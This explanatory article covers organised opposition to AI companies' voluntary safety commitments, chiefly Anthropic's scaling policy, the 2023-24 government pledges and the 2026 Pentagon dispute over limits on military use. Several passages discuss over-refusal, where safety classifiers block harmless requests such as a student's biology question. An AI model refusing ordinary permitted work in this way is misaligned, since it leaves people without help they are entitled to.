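# Organised opposition to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

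## What do AI companies promise about safety, and who can press them to change it?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company to limit, test, delay or oversee its AI beyond what the law requires. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have made many of these promises since 2023, some at a government's request and some on their own initiative. The promises cover what customers may do with a model, how the company tests it, and when it would delay training the next one. Officials, investors and customers have organised against these promises. Some consider them obstructive, partisan or too expensive, while others consider them too weak or a poor substitute for law.

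### Five kinds of commitment

AI companies' safety promises fall into five kinds. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, has made all five kinds, so it can serve as an example for each.

A usage restriction bars customers from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's app. Individual contracts can also restrict use. Anthropic has said that its contracts with the US Department of War never included two uses, one of them mass domestic surveillance, and should not include them now. The Pentagon's attempt to remove those limits became the central dispute of 2026.

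A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that these policies commonly include capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limits on access and behaviour once the model is in use, and conditions for halting deployment. One example is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now keeps a well-funded team from developing a new biological or chemical weapon. For each threshold, the policy separately lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

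Other promises concern safeguards built into how a model behaves. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against weapons misuse. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen a user's request and the model's answer, with exemptions for trusted users. Customers mostly notice such safeguards when a harmless request is blocked. This fault, called over-refusal, gives them a reason to complain that a policy document alone would not.

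Pledges to delay or pause come with conditions. Under its policy, Anthropic would delay development and deployment if it had, or would soon have, a model able to automate AI research and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. The delay would last until the company could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A company can also delay when its own rules don't require it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his reasons, which were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said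 the step was proactive and not prompted by any incident. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and set a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on later ones.

Governance structures are meant to make the other promises harder to abandon. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to call for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators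 permanent access to the company* that in September Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI companies made their first joint safety promises to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Pledges that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any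 then on the market. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies signed that September.

On the day the pledges were announced, Fortune (2023) observed that some called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the pledges only a first step towards binding obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine similarly wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges supply "some measure of accountability" while binding rules move slowly through the legislative process.

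The commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further in one respect, by requiring each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If nothing could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, so a signatory can soften its framework and still keep to the clause on transparency. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK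 government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

Nobody has repealed either set of promises, because neither was law. The companies meant the 2023 pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the pledges still apply on their own terms. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered only "an early outline" of what frontier AI legislation might contain. But the administration that collected the pledges has left office, and the text never gave any agency the job of checking them, so outsiders have had to ask the companies about their progress. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, requested progress statements in December 2024,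 Amazon and Google replied with their own accounts of their conduct. Schrantz (2025), answering for Amazon, described the company's testing and watermarking in general terms and said that it was acting in line with the commitments. Google's answer went through the pledges one by one.

The Seoul summit had a more lasting effect because it produced documents. METR's March 2025 review examined nine policies published since its previous count. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this type then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so some of what companies first promised voluntarily is now law. Companies still make voluntary commitments, though. In September 2026, Anthropic and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump in which they promised to police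 themselves.

### Why "voluntary" matters

A company can change a voluntary commitment without anyone else's consent. Anthropic calls its scaling policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under this procedure. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences.

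This is why pressure on the company can be enough. Opponents of a scaling policy have to persuade only one chief executive and one board, who may already be wondering what they lose by keeping it, whereas opponents of a statute have to win over a legislature or a court. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that commitment with the narrower conditions about competitors. Anthropic said that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Eadicicco and Goldman reported in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about* that Anthropic said it had always meant its measures to be flexible. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum the same week, but the timing does not show whether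 it caused the change.

Revision can also strengthen a promise, as when the Trust gained its powers over outside review. Backing out of a promise may make it harder to recruit, if Amodei is right that safety practices attract staff. He argues that rivals copy a practice once a few job candidates have told them it was why they chose Anthropic, and he calls this the "Race to the Top". This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the blogger thezvi suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

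Some promises become enforceable, most simply through a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the company and the user, and they include the usage policy. The contract binds the user but gives them no obvious right to insist that Anthropic keep the policy's bans in force for everyone else. A limit written into a negotiated contract is stronger, because neither side can alter it alone while the contract runs.

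Consumer-protection law offers a second route. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, so a company that advertises a safety test and does not carry it out risks a claim. Under securities law, a company that makes a materially false statement in a filing, including one about its safeguards, risks action by its investors and the regulator. This has applied to Anthropic as a listed company since 19 November 2026. But both bodies of law chiefly punish companies whose conduct doesn't match their statements, so a company that openly announces it is dropping a promise avoids most of the risk.

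A statute can require a company to follow its own published framework, as SB 53 does for the largest developers. Anthropic handles that law's requirements in separate compliance documents, which leaves the more ambitious parts of its scaling policy voluntary.

### What counts as organised opposition

Organised opposition to a commitment is coordinated action, by a group or by an institution using its resources, intended to make a company change what it has promised.

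Customers who complain about a refusal become organised opposition when somebody collects their complaints and attaches a demand. Until then, even ten thousand separate complaints do not count, although the company may well give way to them. A single pension fund or ministry does count, because it is already an organisation and has something to withhold.

Rivals are harder to classify as opponents. A competitor that sells a less restricted model puts pressure on a company without opposing its commitments. But if that competitor lobbies a government department to insist on an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, it is opposing the commitments of every vendor that refuses the term. The difference matters when explaining why a company weakened its commitments, because ordinary competition could have the same effect without any campaign. Anthropic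 gave competition as the reason for version 3.0.

An employee petition that asks a company to keep or drop a promise fits the definition, even though the signatories work inside the firm. The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 fits it less well. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and, according to Eadicicco and Goldman, feared that he was moving too fast for safety. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and the board took him back within days. The revolt defeated a governance structure intended to protect safety, but its aim was to bring Altman back, which makes it a fight over leadership.

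A campaign against an AI law targets a legislature, so it is also out of scope, even when its backers dislike the voluntary promises too. Its success can still matter indirectly, because companies can revise a promise that never becomes law.

Pressure to loosen is an organised effort to make a company drop or relax a commitment, and pressure to tighten is an effort to make it strengthen the commitment or accept binding rules. The same group can apply both. The US government collected safety pledges in 2023, demanded through the Pentagon in February 2026 that Anthropic drop limits on use, and in September asked the industry to police itself more closely. A business customer might want fewer refusals for its own staff and stricter controls on everyone else's. A single revision can also tighten a policy in one respect and loosen it in another. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, from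 a service that tracks changes in company terms, reports that the November 2026 version of the usage policy added provisions on weapons development and clarified that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such.

### Exit, voice and coercion

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort and directly reduces revenue, but managers don't learn why people left. A customer who cancels Claude because it refuses too much looks the same in the accounts as one who cancels because it refuses too little. Voice takes more effort but lets people explain what is wrong, and managers listen more closely when the person objecting could plausibly leave.

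A boycott is an organised refusal to buy. It combines exit and voice, because many customers leave and the organisers state why. A buycott is the reverse, in which customers reward a company by buying from it. Customers can also use voice alone, through complaints, open letters or contract negotiations.

Investors can exit by selling their shares or declining to buy any. Once a company is listed, a sale only passes the shares to someone else, and it hurts the company by lowering the share price, which makes new capital more expensive and staff shares worth less. Refusing to buy has more effect before an offering, when the company is waiting for the cash. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion. Investors can also use their voice through letters, meetings with management and shareholder proposals, which are usually advisory resolutions put to a vote at the annual meeting, though Anthropic's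 share classes and its Trust limit what votes can achieve there. ANI's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure* reports that Amodei promised at the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", which is also a voluntary commitment. In the market's first response, the shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but too much other news affects one day's price for the rise to show that investors approved.

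Governments buy AI, so officials can do everything a customer can. They also have coercion, the power to impose a penalty beyond taking their own business elsewhere. In its February ultimatum, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Cancelling the contract would have been exit, which is open to any buyer. Blacklisting is coercion because it can close off business with others as well. The formal instrument is a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which shuts the supplier out of certain government contracts.

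Governments can force AI companies to tighten their safety commitments as well as loosen them. In his November essay, Amodei calls for rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Customers and shareholders can ask a company to hold back such a model, but only a state can forbid every company under its jurisdiction to build one.

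## What reasons do opponents give, and how good are they?

Opponents of voluntary safety commitments object to who makes the decisions, who pays for them, or how little one company's promise can achieve. Few say safety doesn't matter. Five of their six main arguments are for loosening the commitments, and the sixth is for replacing them with law.

### Elected governments should decide how lawful force is used

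In February 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected to Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and everyone else complies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it more harshly in a statement that Nguyen (2026) reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Spelled out, the argument runs:

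1. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide how the state uses force.
2. Those people have already made rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
3. A vendor that forbids a use those rules allow is overruling them.
4. A military that depends on a product cannot replace it overnight, so the vendor's restriction works as a veto.
5. A vendor should therefore sell to the military without such limits, or not sell to it at all.

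The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's programme, objects mainly to the military depending on a company that can restrict how its software is used. Its lawyer Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Fortune (2026) quotes Michael on a similar practical worry about what would happen if the software went down, or a guardrail triggered a refusal, in the middle of a fight. Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, adds that even a harmless-looking term such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, so a contract with that term gives the company a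 say in the judgement.

The best reply accepts much of this. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) agrees in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Lockheed Martin shouldn't sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then choose its missions. But companies may also choose their customers and terms, so Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can find another supplier. Amodei (2026) conceded in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department may pick contractors who share its vision. The argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers. To justify blacklisting, opponents would also have to show that a supplier that sets conditions endangers even those who have stopped relying on it. An appeals court nonetheless sided with the Pentagon on the designation in September 2026.

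The claim that elected officials have already made the rules is also weaker than it sounds. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now combine those records into a profile of anyone's life. No legislature considered that possibility when it wrote the law. Some of the rules are guidelines rather than statutes, and Rozenshtein noted on a Lawfare podcast that the department could rewrite the ones OpenAI might be counting on for protection. In such cases, a vendor's limit overrules the department more than it overrules Congress.

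The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic, disputes that the company had a veto, because the contract didn't allow it to cut the military off suddenly. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is weaker support for his case, because a majority in a survey doesn't authorise a company, or a general, to set policy.

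### Safety talk serves regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to police it. The columnist Erick Erickson, in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major long-distance airline in 40 years under the airlines' influence.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until March 2026, uses "regulatory capture" more loosely, to mean rules that favour incumbents. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In a May 2025 podcast, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called loss of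 control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said that nothing supported the level of alarm. In his account, exaggerated fears lead legislators to pass demanding rules that Anthropic can afford to follow, but that start-ups and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot. Anthropic then has fewer rivals. By August 2026 Sacks was also warning that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would make new models wait for approval while China, without such rules, pulled ahead.

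Amodei replied a week after the original charge, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He argued that harming start-ups would make no commercial sense, because tens of thousands of them buy Anthropic's models. As for China, he thought selling it American chips was a far greater danger than a state law covering only the largest developers.

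The exemption only partly answers the charge. Kevin Frazier notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. A small company that builds on a large developer's model may bear some of the cost indirectly, and one that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) accepts that large firms usually find compliance easier. He draws a comparison with food-safety rules, which probably favour restaurant chains, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. He adds that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does.

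Outsiders can't settle Sacks's claim about motive. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, remarks that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. That counts against his claim, though a company can lose one administration's favour and still profit from a state's law. Even if Sacks is right, a rule that benefits the company backing it can also benefit the public.

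Capture can also work through weak rules, since large developers could gain from a mild federal law that displaced stricter state ones. In September 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. The company's head of federal affairs defended it as a narrow trade for a stronger national standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the standard was nowhere near strong enough. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) raises a worry closer to Erickson's, that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from a circle with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. That would be a reason for strict rules on evaluators' independence.

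These points all concern laws. A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, so it cannot shut rivals out of the market unless a legislature copies it. Someone who fully accepts Sacks's argument has a reason to oppose certain bills, but hardly any reason to want Anthropic to drop a promise that puts Anthropic at a disadvantage.

### Safeguards impose politics, or treat adults as children

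Hegseth wants military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He promised in a January speech at SpaceX that the department's AI "will not be woke" (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*). The slogan has a serious argument behind it. Someone has to decide what a model refuses, and their moral and political views will affect the decision. A few companies in one region make these decisions for millions of users, and when they call the result safety, people who disagree have no obvious way to contest it.

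Sacks fears that government would make this worse. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts that a federal department with power over releases would demand that developers suppress "disinformation" and dissenting views. He says officials pressed social media companies to do the same during the pandemic.

The evidence that Claude has a distinctive political slant is weak. Amodei cites a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less biased than most major competitors. He also cites Stanford research in which users rated many rival models as more biased. He chose which studies to cite, they cover old models, and he concedes that no model is balanced in every reply. Still, the conservative institute's finding is some evidence against the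 "woke" charge. The limits in dispute with the Pentagon are not especially partisan either, since members of both parties in Congress have objected to warrantless purchases of Americans' data. A contract expresses a value judgement whether it bans mass surveillance or permits it.

Paternalism is a separate complaint, and companies make it too. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would relax some restrictions, on the principle that it should treat adult users like adults. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it worse for many users without such problems. The underlying principle comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may restrain a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good.

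Mill's harm principle supports the critics' objections to some safeguards but not others. It supports them when a model won't discuss the risks of a legal drug or write a bleak short story, but not when it refuses to help someone with a pathogen, because the people at risk are strangers. Over-refusal is a harder case, because a classifier meant to stop weapons work also blocks a student's ordinary biology question, which restricts an innocent adult to protect other people. That is a good reason to make the classifier more precise, but a poor reason to remove it unless the errors are common and the protection is slight.

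### Managers may not spend shareholders' money on social aims

The standard case against corporate good works still comes from two essays written long before modern AI. In *The Dangers of Social Responsibility* (1958), Theodore Levitt worried more that such efforts would succeed than that they would be wasteful. He argued that a corporation that took charge of its employees' and neighbours' welfare would gain the kind of power over their lives that the medieval church had. He wanted business to pursue profit honestly and leave the general welfare to government.

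Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970) argues that a manager is the shareholders' employee and owes them what they want, which is usually as much profit as possible within the law and ethical custom. A manager who gives up profit for a social aim is spending money that belongs to the shareholders, to customers if prices rise, or to staff if wages fall. Friedman thought this amounts to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected officials. He did not object to "responsible" conduct that pays for itself, though he disliked the pretence that it was done for social reasons.

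On this view, a company that gives up a $200 million contract to keep a usage restriction has imposed the cost on its owners. The law student David Gantt (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that fiduciary duty disfavours such costly limits once a company answers to public shareholders. Amodei has not claimed that every such choice is profitable, and Gantt quotes him as willing to accept costs that "cut into our margins".

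Stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in *Strategic Management* (1984), contradicts the premise that managers serve shareholders alone. Employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours also contribute to a company and bear risks from it, so managers must take their interests into account. A serious accident with a powerful model would hurt many people who own no shares. But an old weakness of the theory is that it gives no rule for how much profit to give up for whom, and a manager who can justify a decision by the interests of any of five groups is hard to hold to account.

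Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make an argument that Friedman would find harder to dismiss, because it keeps the shareholders in charge. Their paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) points out that shareholders care about more than money. Friedman would answer that the company should earn the profit, pay it out and let each owner give to good causes. This works when owners can undo the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't. For example, Hart and Zingales suggest that Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if the company stops selling high-capacity ammunition magazines than if they donate their dividends to gun control. The reasoning fits AI well, because shareholders can't use their dividends to get back stolen model weights or reverse an epidemic.

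Their reply depends on what shareholders want, which they recommend finding out by a vote. According to Chambers (2026), a group of "values-led investors" joined a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in April 2026, but such a group is not a representative sample of shareholders. Stronger evidence of consent is that people who buy Anthropic's shares know it is a public benefit corporation. Friedman's objection therefore has more force against an ordinary company whose managers adopt a social mission after shareholders have invested.

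### One company's restraint is futile, or makes things worse

*In Claude We Trust?*, from the America First Policy Institute, argues that hundreds of other companies would take the work that Anthropic refuses. It cites the precedent of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the programme in 2018 after employees protested, and the paper says Palantir was ready to take its place. Rozenshtein, who is far more sympathetic to Anthropic, agrees that the government will get unconstrained AI elsewhere. An opinion column on Fox News extends the argument to China, saying that no executive there refuses the military access.

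Anthropic reasons in a similar way. It justifies building dangerous technology as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the front. When it dropped its original promise to pause, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Because Anthropic uses this argument to justify building frontier models, it can hardly reject it outright when others use it against usage restrictions.

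Whether the argument succeeds depends on the fraction of withheld use that rivals supply (*r*) and the harm per use of their models relative to the company's (*k*). Restraint reduces harm if *rk* is less than 1, changes nothing if it equals 1, and increases harm if it is greater than 1. "Someone else will do it" is a claim that *r* is close to 1, and "someone worse will do it" adds that *k* is above 1.

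In the Pentagon's case, *r* was low at first. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the switch to another supplier. As competitors signed up, *r* rose. But *k* differed from its value for an unrestricted model. TechInformed reports that on 2 March OpenAI added language to its own Pentagon agreement saying that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits. One company's restraint can thus change what its rivals offer, contrary to what the futility argument assumes. The size of the change is uncertain, because OpenAI's contract also permits "all lawful purposes".

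Some people would refuse the work even if *rk* were exactly 1. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory, knowing that if he declines, a keener chemist will get it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should take the job without further thought leaves out something important, which is that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. Employees have integrity of this kind, but it is less clear that a corporation does.

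### Voluntary promises delay law and leave executives in charge

Gantt agrees with Anthropic's two limits on military use but thinks Anthropic shouldn't be the one to set them, because voters didn't choose its executives and can't remove them. A new chief executive or board could quietly rewrite the terms. The company can hardly monitor what the military does on classified systems, and if the Pentagon broke the contract, a court would be reluctant to stop a military operation. A limit that seems to work also removes the pressure for a better one, because no one protests and Congress turns to other issues without holding hearings. Gantt's historical model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after investigators exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. He suggests that the public might never have demanded the law if a private contract had appeared to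 solve the problem.

Critics often combine Gantt's concern about delay with the charge of safety-washing, but the two need different evidence. Safety-washing means a company doesn't do what it promises. Charles Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, makes that charge when he contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its weakened commitments and its trillion-dollar listing. Gantt's concern applies most strongly to promises a company keeps, because only a credible promise would reassure anyone.

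The best-supported part of Gantt's case is that voluntary commitments are brittle, as Anthropic's revision of its scaling policy illustrates. His claim that they delay regulation is harder to support. In California, the companies' voluntary frameworks led to a law, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill and welcomed the fact that every covered developer would now be held to the standard. Gantt admits that the dispute with the Pentagon drew public attention to the issue. By autumn 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Congress might have acted sooner without the companies' promises, but it has also been slow to regulate technologies that nobody made promises about.

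### Where the arguments conflict

Hegseth and Gantt both object to unelected executives setting the rules for military AI, but they want opposite results. Hegseth wants the executives' limits removed at once, which would let his department decide wherever no law applies. Gantt wants Congress to write its own limits. One way to tell the positions apart is to ask whether someone making the objection would accept a statute containing the same two bans. Michael's appeal to Congress commits him to obeying such a statute, and the America First Policy Institute says that a debate about surveillance belongs in Congress. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes a compromise that would require the executive branch to get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. That would satisfy the demand for elected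 control without trusting either a company or a single department.

Sacks would resist much of this, because he thinks a new regulator is what Anthropic wants. Kahn reports that Sacks considers frontier AI too powerful to be controlled by a few, and that he says Amodei considers it too powerful to share widely. Sacks's view fits poorly with a defence secretary's demand for unrestricted access to the most capable models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's defenders of inconsistency for wanting government control of AI and then opposing it. Wiblin answers that people may favour one use of state power and oppose another, and Andreessen's allies could defend their own positions in the same way.

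Other pairs of objections conflict over facts. Friedman's objection holds only if safety costs shareholders money, while the capture theory holds only if it makes them money. Both can be true of different commitments, but a critic can't consistently use both against the same one. The America First Policy Institute's objections to Anthropic's limits conflict in a similar way. It argues that the limits are futile because hundreds of companies could replace Anthropic, but also that they give Anthropic a veto, which would be weak if Anthropic were so easy to replace. The institute could reply that the veto lasts only until the Pentagon finds a replacement, and is therefore a reason to diversify suppliers.

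### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) identifies three recurring objections to two centuries of progressive change. They are that an attempt to improve something makes it worse (perversity), makes no difference (futility), or endangers an earlier achievement (jeopardy). Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definitions.

"Someone else will do it" is a futility argument, which holds that restraint would achieve nothing. "Someone worse will do it" is a perversity argument, which holds that restraint would backfire. Sacks also argues from perversity when he says that rules meant to restrain powerful companies would entrench them. He adds a jeopardy argument, that the rules would endanger America's lead over China. Others see a danger to civilian control of the military (Hegseth), individual freedom (critics of over-refusal), or the division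 of labour between business and elected government (Friedman and Levitt). Gantt makes a perversity argument too, that promises meant to protect the public would deprive it of stronger protection. Yet he wants more regulation, so the form of an argument doesn't show the politics of the person making it.

Some of the hostility doesn't fit Hirschman's three theses. In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, Richard Shorten argues that these theses describe conservatism, and that reactionaries instead appeal to indignation, decadence and conspiracy. Hegseth's talk of "arrogance and betrayal" expresses indignation, and Sacks's suspicion of a hidden agenda comes close to a conspiracy theory.

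An objection isn't wrong just because it fits Hirschman's classification, even though people used the same kinds of argument against democracy and the welfare state. The New York Review of Books describes the three objections as mechanical and "often wrong", which allows that they are sometimes right. If Erickson's account of the Civil Aeronautics Board is accurate, a body meant to regulate airlines protected them from competition for 40 years, and anyone who predicted this would have been making a perversity argument. Hirschman also found stock arguments among reformers, including that good reforms always reinforce one another and that disaster will follow unless people act now. Amodei uses versions of both when he says that safety helps a company compete and that the world is much closer to real danger than it was in 2023, and he isn't wrong just because these arguments are familiar.

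The labels are more useful for identifying what evidence an argument needs. A futility claim needs evidence that others will replace what the company withholds. A perversity claim also needs evidence that the replacement will do more harm. A jeopardy claim asserts a trade-off, so its proponent has to show how large the loss is and compare it with the gain in safety. The labels also reveal when someone switches arguments. The blog Waggish observes that people often fall back on futility when their stronger claims have failed. Someone who argues first that a safeguard will cripple the military and then that it will have no effect has given up the first argument.

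## How did the Pentagon try to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use?

In early 2026 Hegseth and Michael used their argument about elected control against Anthropic, the one large AI supplier that refused an "all lawful uses" term. They negotiated, set a deadline, and then began to exclude the company from military work. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon spent about seven months replacing Claude.

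### From the contract to the designation

Anthropic put its models on the US government's classified networks in June 2024, and says it was the first frontier AI company to do so. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* puts the value of each contract at up to $200 million. According to Amodei, the department came to use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops.

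Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He ruled them out for now because current models were too unreliable and nobody had built proper oversight for such weapons, so that limit could in principle expire. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds of rights, and more capable models would only strengthen that objection.

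The demand to remove such limits began as a general purchasing rule. On 9 January, Hegseth sent senior leaders a memo setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, gives the deadline as 180 days. Because the rule covered every AI supplier, it would have brought the department into conflict with Anthropic even without the quarrel over Venezuela.

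That quarrel concerned the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an image later circulated showing Claude operating alongside Maven during the raid. Anthropic officials then asked Palantir about it. Scientific American reports that Anthropic denies it meant to signal disapproval of any specific operation. Jeans and Stone, reporting for Reuters, could not determine whether Maven played a part in the raid, so it is uncertain whether the military used the software at all.

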